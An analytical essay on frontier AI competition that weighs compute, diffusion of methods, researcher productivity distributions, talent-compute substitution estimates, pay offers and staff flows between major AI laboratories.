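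Sernau wrote a few weeks after Meta's LLaMA model leaked. By then, outsiders had trained it to follow instructions and run it on a laptop. Much of this work used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the correction might be the product of two matrices with 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer than the layer has. Anyone could try an idea for about $100. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", that its giant models were slowing it down, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also argued that secrecy was pointless because researchers kept leaving for rivals and taking everything they knew with them.

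Sernau's argument about cheap models has held up poorly. Some of the early successes depended on a leader's outputs. Vicuna, a $300 model, learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. On WeirdML, a test of AI models, an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* That model was Llama-3-405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, not from hobbyists with laptops. The delay depends on the test, and by Raschka's measure the same model was only 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out. DeepSeek and Moonshot also caught up by training large models themselves, which Sernau had called the hard path.

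Customers did pay for restricted models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. But they also thought GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks behind that revenue, whereas they believed nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. Sernau may have been right about free substitutes but three years too early, though the new ones are much larger than he expected.

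His point about secrecy has held up better. No single researcher knows everything a laboratory knows, but rivals still reproduced reasoning models quickly. Much of what a good model needs is also public. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 17 pretraining innovations in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek had developed. This shows that public methods are enough for a strong model, but the best model may also need methods that laboratories never published, which the list cannot include.

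### Why a lead might last anyway

A rival that learns one method may gain little if the method works only alongside others. If a recipe has ten parts that are useless separately, and a rival has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it has only an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Fogelson and colleagues mention innovations that suit one company's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software, which would be hard to use elsewhere. But a rival doesn't need the same recipe. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with a simpler method than some it had tried first, so a complicated secret may keep its owner ahead only until someone finds an easier way.

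Methods that work better at large scale favour the developer with more chips even after everyone knows them. Suppose a method multiplies effective compute by a factor proportional to C^0.1, where C is the compute used. If two developers both use the method and one has ten times as much compute, its factor is 1.26 times as large (10^0.1), so the tenfold gap in compute becomes a 12.6-fold gap in effective compute.

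The figures in *Compute Requirements* suggest that a shortage of chips would not have stopped small developers from inventing many of today's pretraining methods. The paper examines 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute in the experiments that each original paper reported. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. Nine used a negligible amount, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. The paper concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow other countries' progress in methods.

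However, among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Few small developers could afford many experiments of that size.

The figures also exclude failed attempts, most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model, and closed laboratories' own methods. A laboratory might have to test 50 cheap ideas to find one that works, then spend far more checking it at full scale. There is therefore good evidence that inventing a method can be cheap, but little evidence about how much it costs to find out which methods to trust. Knowing which methods to trust is also easier to keep secret than the methods themselves.

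### When AI models do the research

A laboratory with a strong unreleased model can use it to find new methods. Epoch AI points out that developers with more compute can also run more copies of their best models on research, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains so far might be noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

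When research is faster, the same diffusion lag, L, gives the leader a larger advantage. Suppose an internal model lets a laboratory make two years of progress in one, raising the annual growth factor, g, from 6 to 36. If L is four months, the laboratory's advantage rises from 1.8 times to 3.3 times and then stops growing, because rivals copy the faster stream of methods with the same delay. The lead keeps compounding only if research keeps accelerating or L gets longer. Research could keep accelerating if each new model speeds it up more than the last, and L could get longer if rivals can't test new methods as fast as the leader's models produce them.

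Waiting for experiments may limit this kind of acceleration. If a research team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for results, an AI that writes the code instantly only doubles its speed. To go faster, the team needs more chips or better-chosen experiments. OpenAI gave long-term research and compute more credit than automation for the 2026 fall in its training loss.

Released models do not show a runaway lead either. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models trailing closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the general gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. If only the leaders were already getting compounding gains from automated research,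 these gaps should have widened. But the evidence is fairly weak, because it excludes internal models and because distillation could pass on some of the leaders' gains even while their methods stayed secret.

### Whether followers can make up a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI argues that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up only if some source of efficiency helps it much more than it helps them. If a method doubles everyone's efficiency, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. This arithmetic is correct, but how long a lead the gap represents depends on how fast effective compute grows. A tenfold gap is a one-year lead when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a lead of less than nine months when it grows 24-fold a year.

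Epoch AI does not expect copying to favor followers enough to offset the leaders' compute advantage, because leaders copy followers too. It cites an estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by only 2–3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is weak evidence about AI methods, because market value is very different from compute efficiency. It also thinks the developers with the most compute find most of the important methods, which would leave followers with more to copy. That is in some tension with its argument, but its conclusion still holds, because even perfect copying would only make the two sides' methods equal, and followers would still have a tenth of the compute.

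Distillation favours followers, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from, but Epoch AI doubts that it is enough. It would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Leaders can also withhold their best models, but they then lose the revenue from selling them.

The argument also depends on the gap staying near tenfold. Epoch AI considers this uncertain because Chinese developers might rent or smuggle more chips, or eventually make enough of their own. It expects little narrowing in the next two or three years, while export controls and China's difficulties in making chips continue. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

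Followers could pass the frontier only by inventing better methods than the leaders. Epoch AI thinks the leaders are also more likely to invent those methods, given their record, but it concedes that their main inventions may not have required much compute. According to *Compute Requirements*, the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Many organisations could have afforded that in 2017, so Google's larger stock of chips does little to explain why its researchers invented the transformer first.

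## Whether a few researchers decide who leads

The transformer paper had eight authors, and many organisations could have afforded their experiments. If a few researchers of that quality produce most of the methods that matter, a company could lead by employing them, even with fewer chips than its rivals. But this would work only if researchers differ enormously in ability and nobody else is close to making the same discoveries.

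### How unequal researchers are

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few cases account for a large share of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the proportion of people who produce more than x is (m/x)^a. Here m is the lowest output anyone has, and a, which must be above 1 for the average to be finite, sets how quickly high performers become rare. The most productive fraction p then produces this share of everything:

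share = p^((a − 1)/a)

With a = 2, the top 1% produce 10% of the total (0.01^0.5). With a = 1.16, the top 20% produce 80% (the 80/20 rule), and the top 1% produce 53%. If output instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a fifth of the average, the top 1% would produce about 1.5%.

Alfred Lotka wrote about the uneven productivity of scientists in 1926. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, counting articles by 490,185 researchers in the five leading journals of each of 54 fields from January 2000 to June 2009. A Pareto distribution fitted better than a normal one in every field. In agriculture, for example, a normal distribution would give about 35 of the 25,006 authors ten or more articles, but 460 had that many.

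Those 460 people did not dominate their field, though. They were 1.8% of the authors and received at least 10% of the author credits. Based on the average and standard deviation that O'Boyle and Aguinis report, their share was at most about 23%. Under the 80/20 rule it would have been 58%.

The sample also left out everyone who had published nothing in the chosen journals. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme results may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. According to Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, the key demonstration by Beck, Beatty and Sackett sampled only the upper tail of a normal distribution. Most people in such a sample are just above the cut-off and a few are far above it, so the sample is skewed even though the whole population is not.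 An AI laboratory that hires only excellent researchers is such a sample, so its best people might stand out from their colleagues without being many times as productive.

Another weakness is that O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the Pareto distribution only with the normal one. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) was a stricter test, comparing seven distributions on 229 samples of workers, including the same fields of research. A pure power law, whose standard form is the Pareto distribution, best described only five samples. For 75% of the samples, including computer science, the best fit was a distribution whose tail eventually falls off exponentially, so extreme performers are much rarer than Pareto's formula implies. Computer science probably has stars, but a figure like 53% for the top 1% looks too high.

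However, these figures all count articles, so they give the transformer paper the same weight as a minor one. The value of methods seems to be distributed far more unequally than the number of articles. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains they measured to two methods, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. This is good evidence that a few methods matter most, but weaker evidence that a few people do. Many equally good researchers may have been looking for a method that would produce such large gains, and the team that found one may have been lucky.

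### When a star disappears

Sudden deaths come closer to an experiment than article counts, which cannot show what a group would have produced without its best member. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still doing research. It compared their collaborators at American medical schools, about 47 for each star, with similar scientists whose own star collaborators were still alive. After a star's death, collaborators' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Across 47 collaborators, that loss equals the output of two to four average collaborators, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

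The collaborators seem to have lost a source of ideas, since those who worked on topics close to the star's lost more than the rest. Collaborators of stars with good connections to the main government funder did not lose more than others, which makes it less likely that they had mainly benefited from the star's influence. Close and recent collaborators did not lose significantly more either, so gaps in current projects cannot explain the whole decline. MIT News reported that the losses appeared only several years after the death. AI research moves faster than biology, but a company that loses a star could still look unharmed for a while.

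After a star scientist died, the star's field did better than the star's collaborators. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that scientists who had not worked with the star then published markedly more in the field. An earlier version of the study, quoted in *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), put the increase at 8% on average. These extra articles were unusually likely to be highly cited and were often written by newcomers to the field. A star can therefore hold others back, as might a senior researcher at an AI company whose favourite approach gets most of the experiments.

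In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared how losing scientists and losing facilities affected German university departments. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, most of them because they were Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed facilities. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted, while losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others.

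University buildings are not very comparable to chips, so this result is weak evidence that people matter more than chips. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, consider it typical of generic facilities and basic equipment, which universities can readily replace. OpenAI or Google could probably replace a tenth of its chips fairly easily too, but a Chinese company under American export controls might not be able to. A physicist in a damaged building could also keep working on theory, whereas nobody can train a large model without chips.

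### Contribution measured as delay

A very productive researcher may still be easy to do without, because others may be about to find the same things. Her contribution is better measured by how much later each of her methods would have arrived without her. If someone else would have found a method four months later, that method counts as a four-month contribution.

Suppose one researcher finds ten useful methods, each of which others would have found within a month. Another finds a single method of the same value, which nobody else would have found for two years. The first looks ten times as productive, but she saved at most ten months in total, while the second saved 24.

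Kingma and Welling published the variational autoencoder less than a month before a team at DeepMind did, so they brought the method forward by less than a month. Measured by how much sooner the method arrived, the DeepMind team contributed nothing, although its work was just as original.

Nobody knows how long other researchers would have taken to invent the transformer, because once Google published it they had no reason to keep looking. Epoch AI equated the transformer with almost two years of progress, but that figure describes how much it improved efficiency.

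How much a star researcher adds to a company's lead also depends on where the next person to make the same discovery works. If a colleague would have found the method four months later, the company would take four months longer without its star but might still be first. If only a rival would have found it, the company would be behind until it learned the rival's secret.

The more a company's discoveries are concentrated among its best researchers, the more it slows down when they leave. Suppose a company makes an important discovery every ten weeks on average, and then loses the most productive 1% of its researchers. If they made 10% of the discoveries, the average wait rises to about 11 weeks (10/0.9). If they made 53%, it rises to about 21 weeks (10/0.47). Both figures assume that nobody takes over their work. Other researchers would probably take over some of it, since newcomers entered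 the fields of scientists who died.

### Small and large teams in AI

Small teams have reached the frontier more than once. xAI started in 2023, had about 20 early engineers on Grok, and released Grok 3 in February 2025, only 23 weeks after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But it also had a very large number of chips, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. xAI's rise is therefore at least as much an example of the value of chips as of the value of a few good engineers. Anthropic also began small, in 2021, but its founders came from OpenAI and had experience training large models.

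DeepSeek is better evidence of what talent can do, because it came close to OpenAI with far less compute. Epoch AI sees DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention and its reinforcement learning algorithm as signs of excellent research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. It is hard to say how much of this came from a few individuals.

Excellent researchers have also failed to reach the frontier. Several of the researchers who invented the transformer left Google and founded companies, including Character.AI, Cohere and Adept. None of these was among the five frontier laboratories whose chips Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. They had much less compute than the leaders, but some also had other aims, such as Cohere, which concentrates on selling models to businesses.

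A large staff doesn't guarantee success either. When GPT-4 came out, Google was behind OpenAI, even though it had many more AI researchers and had invented the transformer. Amazon employs many engineers and is one of the largest owners of AI compute, but it was not among the five frontier laboratories. BLOOM's paper had hundreds of authors, and the model was about the same size as GPT-3, which OpenAI had described two years earlier in a paper with 31 authors.

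Author lists at the leading companies have grown quickly, from eight names on the transformer paper to hundreds of contributors to GPT-4. This is consistent with large training runs needing many different skills. A few people could still be decisive, because a list of 300 names may include ten who made the important choices and many who ran tests or kept the chips working. Companies may also have become more generous about whom they list.

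People mostly remember the small teams that succeeded. A fair test would need to include every small, talented team that tried to build a leading model, even those that ran out of money before anyone had heard of them. Without that, the successes show that a small team can be enough when it has the chips, but not how much better its chances are than a large team's.

### Compute, colleagues and credit

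A researcher's record also depends on how many chips her employer gives her. Suppose two researchers are equally good and each experiment has a 2% chance of producing a useful method. One has enough chips to run 200 experiments a year and the other has enough for 50. On average, the first finds four methods a year and the second finds one. If their employer mistakes this for a difference in talent and gives the first researcher even more chips, the gap will grow the next year.

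Good colleagues have a similar effect, because they improve ideas and catch mistakes. The most famous researcher in a group may also get the credit for work that ten people did together. Another company that hires her for that work would then gain less than it expects.

Some evidence suggests that early success does not usually lead to more success. Joo and colleagues attribute the exponential tails in most of their samples to steady differences in how fast people produce. If early success did lead to more, they would expect a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail. They found one in mathematics but not in computer science. This evidence is quite indirect, though, because a steady difference in output could just as easily come from a steady difference in chips.

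Epoch AI thinks the developers with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, partly because they can pay more. If so, someone who compares companies only by their chips will credit the chips with some of what the researchers did, and someone who counts only famous researchers will make the opposite mistake. Chip counts may still rank companies fairly well even if talent matters a lot, because companies with more chips would tend to have better researchers. They will be most misleading about a company like DeepSeek, whose researchers are better than its stock of chips would suggest.

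A laboratory could separate talent from circumstances better than any outsider can. It could choose a group of researchers without regard to their past success, give them equal compute for a year, and see whether those who had done best before still did best.

### Whether talent can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a company short of chips can make up for the shortage with more research labour. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers help less and less without extra chips. If σ is 0, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars.

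Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L as follows, where γ is the weight of compute:

F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will then choose K and L so that

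ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by increasing compute per employee more than in proportion, σ must be above 1. On this basis Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute close substitutes.

But experiments also need more compute as models grow, so in an alternative version Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, E = xK/T. T is the compute the company uses to train its models, and x adjusts for experiments smaller than a full training run. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. The cost of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from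 0. If σ is 0, no number of extra researchers could make up for missing experiments.

The table shows how much more research labour a company would need to match a rival with more compute. The figures come from the formula above, with compute and labour starting at equal weight (γ = 0.5). The σ = 0 figures also depend on the assumption that both companies train models of the same size.

| σ | Labour needed to offset a 2.8-fold compute gap | Labour needed to offset a tenfold compute gap |
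|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| 1 | 2.8× | 10× |
| 0.89 | 3.2× | 24× |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Whitfill and Wu also produced the 0.89 estimate, by calculating the price of compute differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike 2.58, and implies that ten times as many researchers would be needed in the tenfold case. The higher estimate, σ = 2.58, also has the absurd implication that a company with 3.1 times as many researchers as its rival could match it without any research compute.

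The estimate near 0 is no more reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. If the number of employees had not changed either, the regression would have given exactly 0 whatever the true answer was. The assumed ratio comes from a report on OpenAI's spending in 2024 and conflicts with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

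A more basic limitation is that Whitfill and Wu count employees as if all were equally good. They tested whether a company can replace chips with more people, but not with better ones. Better researchers are probably a closer substitute for chips, because they waste fewer experiments. If an ordinary researcher needs 20 experiments to find an improvement and an excellent one needs 10, the excellent one uses half the compute.

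Skill can also raise x, which Whitfill and Wu treat as fixed. A team that can trust very small tests, like those OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's final error, can run far more of them on the same chips. A few people who are very good at designing such tests could therefore partly make up for a shortage of chips.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a middle position. It assumes a σ of 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in American data. With that weight, 2.7 times the labour would offset a tenfold compute gap. But the 70% figure covers all kinds of research, and AI laboratories probably spend a much larger share on equipment. If labour's weight were 0.3, the company would need about 215 times the labour to offset the same gap.

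More recent work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts, citing Whitfill and Wu, that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves a full account to later research. Its model also treats the tasks within AI research as complements, so slow progress on one holds back the rest. If that is right, a brilliant architecture designer adds less when her colleagues can't produce good data or keep a large training run going.

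A company's gain from a few star researchers depends on both the tail and σ. A company with 990 researchers might hire ten more, who become its most productive 1%. If a is 1.16, the ten multiply its research labour by 2.1. That would offset the 2.8-fold compute gap between the first and fifth frontier laboratories if σ is 2.58, but not if σ is 1 or lower. If a is 2, the ten multiply research labour by only 1.1, which isn't enough to offset the gap at any σ in the table.

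## What pay offers, hires and departures reveal

Laboratories don't publish how good their researchers are, but outsiders can often find out roughly what companies pay them, where they choose to work and when they leave. Companies and researchers know things outsiders don't, so their choices could reveal a lead that no released model shows. But those choices also depend on share prices, ambition and company size, which have little to do with who has the better methods.

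### Pay as a price

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute, and a researcher finds ways to save 1% of it that nobody else there would have found. Her work is worth $100 million a year to the company. At a company that spends a tenth as much on compute, the same work is worth $10 million a year. The companies with the most compute should therefore make the highest offers, so an outsider who treats high pay as a separate sign of strength is partly counting compute twice.

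Compute bills are now large enough to justify very high pay. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. That half comes to roughly $100 billion a year, 1% of which is about $1 billion.

But a researcher's pay also depends on who else wants to hire her. If only one company can use her skill, it needs to offer only slightly more than her next best job pays. If several can, the bidding should stop roughly where the second-highest bidder gives up. Her pay then roughly indicates what that bidder thought she was worth, and the winner may value her at much more.

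Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that superstars earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at frontier laboratories. It argues that a small advantage in ability could produce this gap, because one person's improvement reaches every user of a model and a laboratory short of compute cannot replace good judgement with more staff. In its example, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something from three of them and a very good researcher from two, but a second very good researcher may learn only from the same two.

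A company might also pay to keep a researcher away from a competitor. If she would add $60 million a year to the company's business, and would cost it $30 million a year by working for a rival, the company can rationally offer her up to $90 million a year.

Overbidding is likely too, because nobody knows in advance what a researcher will contribute. Suppose she would be worth $50 million to any of five companies, and each company's estimate has a standard deviation of $20 million. On average, the highest estimate is about $73 million and the second highest about $60 million. If the companies bid up to their own estimates, the winner pays around $60 million for someone worth $50 million, even though the individual estimates are unbiased.

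Rising share prices can make an ordinary pay offer look unusually large. In May 2025 Anthropic bought back shares from staff at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A year later Anthropic estimated its own value at $965 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. An employee who received $2 million of shares at the first valuation would have about $31 million at the second, or somewhat less because Anthropic issued new shares in between. A rival may have to offer her that much even though Anthropic did not decide in 2025 that she was worth $31 million, because by leaving she would lose any shares she has not yet earned by staying.

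Companies may be paying researchers partly for their knowledge rather than their skill. Epoch AI points out that top researchers remember the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. However, offers often spread payment over four years, while those results may be out of date within one. This suggests that companies mainly want the researchers' future work.

### What pay records contain

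The most reliable pay figures come from official records, but these end before ChatGPT came out and so miss the recent boom. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. Adjusted for inflation, earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while earnings for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The offers reported in 2025 were many times higher than any of these figures.

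More recently, Anthropic's share-sale documents showed $2.2 billion of stock compensation for the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Another $26.8 billion had yet to appear in its accounts. That is about $5 million for each of the 5,300 employees it had in September, a headcount reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

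The $2.2 billion leaves out restricted stock units, a common form of share award, because Anthropic could not count them as an expense until its listing was probable. Before the filing, anyone who compared Anthropic's stock compensation with a listed company's would have greatly underestimated its pay. The filing also gives no breakdown by employee, so outsiders can't tell whether a few researchers receive most of the shares.

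### Meta's offers and Google's payment for Shazeer

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often approached candidates himself, according to OODA Loop. Press reports put some packages at $100 million or more, though Epoch AI calls the $100 million offers "alleged". *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Schneier, 2026) gives the largest figure, a reported offer of $250 million over four years to a start-up founder. That is $62.5 million a year, which an employer would recoup if the founder saved it 1% of a $6.25 billion compute bill.

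Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that he would not match Meta's very high offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. His statement is good evidence that the reported offers were unusually high, but it does not confirm any particular sum.

Google's payment for Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, was larger still. Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI. Google brought him back for about $2.7 billion, according to press reports such as 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese article on departures from Google, and made him co-lead of Gemini. Character.AI announced his return in August 2024, along with an agreement to license its technology to Google.

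That sum overstates the price of one researcher, because Google also got Shazeer's co-founder, other members of the research team and the licence, and part of the money went to Character.AI's investors. Schneier calls such deals "reverse-acquihires", in which a company takes a start-up's best staff without buying the start-up. Shazeer announced on 18 June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, less than two years after his return. Google overpaid if it had expected him to stay for a decade, but the deal may still have been worthwhile for a company of its size if he sped up Gemini's development by even a few months.

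Refusing such an offer may be better evidence of a lead than the offer itself. A Meta recruiter has to guess how good Anthropic's unreleased models are, while an Anthropic researcher may use them every day. If she turns down $100 million from Meta, she may know that her employer has a lead. But she may also stay because she likes her colleagues or expects Anthropic's shares to rise, so one refusal is weak evidence. Many refusals at one company would be stronger evidence, but companies rarely disclose them.

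### How analysts build flow data

Most data on job moves come from professional profiles, mainly on LinkedIn. An analyst collects each person's employers and employment dates, decides which jobs count as AI work, and records a move whenever someone's next job is at a different company. The choices made at each step can change the result.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, searched the job titles and descriptions in about 535 million employment records for 213 AI-related terms. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used a similar method on American records and found about 1.2 million AI workers. Many of them are probably not researchers, since an ordinary software engineer or consultant may mention machine learning in a profile. The method would also miss a researcher whose profile gives only the title "member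 of technical staff", without a description.

A narrower definition suits frontier laboratories better. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki counted members of technical staff and left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical employees. This excludes people like Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, but it prevents growth in sales staff from being counted as growth in research staff. SignalFire (2026) found that recruitment, finance and legal staff alone made up almost 17% of employees at six AI laboratories.

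Analysts also have to decide whether to count a subsidiary as a separate employer. The Pragmatic Engineer found that Google DeepMind's largest source of recruits was internal transfers, which can greatly strengthen DeepMind without adding anyone to Google. A dataset that treats DeepMind as a separate employer counts these transfers as arrivals. Li and colleagues merged subsidiaries with their parent companies, so their dataset would not record them as moves.

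LinkedIn profiles are little help with Chinese companies because the site closed its last service for mainland China in 2023. This gap is serious because DeepSeek seems to be one of the developers most likely to have better researchers than its chip count suggests.

Press reports are an even less reliable basis for counting moves. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* counts 68 moves between frontier laboratories from January 2025 to 20 August 2026, most of them to or from Meta. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* counts 14 over the same period plus one week. The two automated counts also differ on which companies mattered most.

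### Correcting for growth and size

The table combines Zeki's figures with retention rates from SignalFire (2025). The DeepMind ratio is for the third quarter of 2026, and the other ratios are for 2025.

| | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Employees still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 67% |
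| Meta | 3 | Not reported | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | 27% | 78% |

Anthropic leads on all three measures, but the arrivals ratio exaggerates its advantage. Suppose two companies each lose 10% of their researchers in a year. One grows by 10%, so it must hire 20%, and its ratio is 2 to 1. The other grows by 150%, so it must hire 160%, and its ratio is 16 to 1. Both are equally good at keeping people. If g is yearly growth and r is the ratio of arrivals to departures, the proportion of staff who leave is:

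d = g / (r − 1)

On Zeki's figures, Anthropic loses about 7% of its researchers and engineers a year and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough because they combine growth rates averaged over several years with ratios for 2025 alone. SignalFire's retention rates imply similar yearly losses of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. The difference between the companies is probably real, though much smaller than the ratios of 22 and 5.7 suggest.

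SignalFire is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and promotes its data platform as an advantage in finding start-ups and staff, so it has an interest in producing striking figures, although it is fairly frank in its method note. The data come from profiles that people write themselves. The retention rates cover all employees, not just researchers, and the figure for Meta covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

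The rates also describe people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was very small then. If its 80% rate were based on 150 people, for instance, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, too large to distinguish it from DeepMind's 78%. SignalFire's 2026 report has no new retention rates for individual laboratories, but articles published that year still quote the old ones.

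SignalFire's best-known figures are that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. It does not publish the counts or say whether it adjusted for company size. If 80 engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic and ten went the other way, but OpenAI had three times as many engineers, an OpenAI engineer would have been only 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. SignalFire acknowledges that it expected part of the flow from DeepMind, which had a larger and longer-serving staff.

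Zeki's figures on expertise need a similar correction. If two people joined DeepMind for every one who left, its number of specialists in large language models and related systems grew over the 12 months, although Nolan describes a net loss. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined, so for every 100 leavers DeepMind lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31. It may still have lost more experienced people than it hired.

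### Whether flows predict results

Google is a useful test because it lost so many well-known people in 2026. The day after Shazeer announced his departure, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic. In August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind. Google still announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later. According to Zvi, Carbon topped a new index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

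This does not prove that Google could do without them. Suppose a method takes six months of research, three months of pretraining and three months of post-training and testing. A model released in September 2026 would depend on research that began in September 2025, when Shazeer and Jumper were still at Google. Shazeer co-led Gemini, so he may have contributed a great deal to the new models. If his departure hurt Google, the effect is more likely to appear in models released in 2027.

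New recruits need longer to make a difference if they must first work out a notice period and learn their new employer's systems. Meta did most of its hiring in the summer of 2025 and released Muse Spark in April 2026, nine or ten months later. That probably gave its recruits time to influence the model's training, but less time to develop new methods for it. Meta was also using the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so even a very good model would not show how much the recruits had contributed.

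Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in July 2026 that several of Meta's prized recruits had quickly left, some for OpenAI. Meta may have kept what they taught their colleagues, but it also had to replace them and pick up any projects they had left unfinished. If Meta's next models disappoint, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the hiring failed or the departures caused the problem.

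Thinking Machines Lab seems to fit the idea that departures are a bad sign. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded it in February 2025 with about 20 former OpenAI employees, and it raised $2 billion before it had a product. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that Andrew Tulloch had left for Meta by October 2025, and that Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went to OpenAI in January 2026. Axios reported in July that Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

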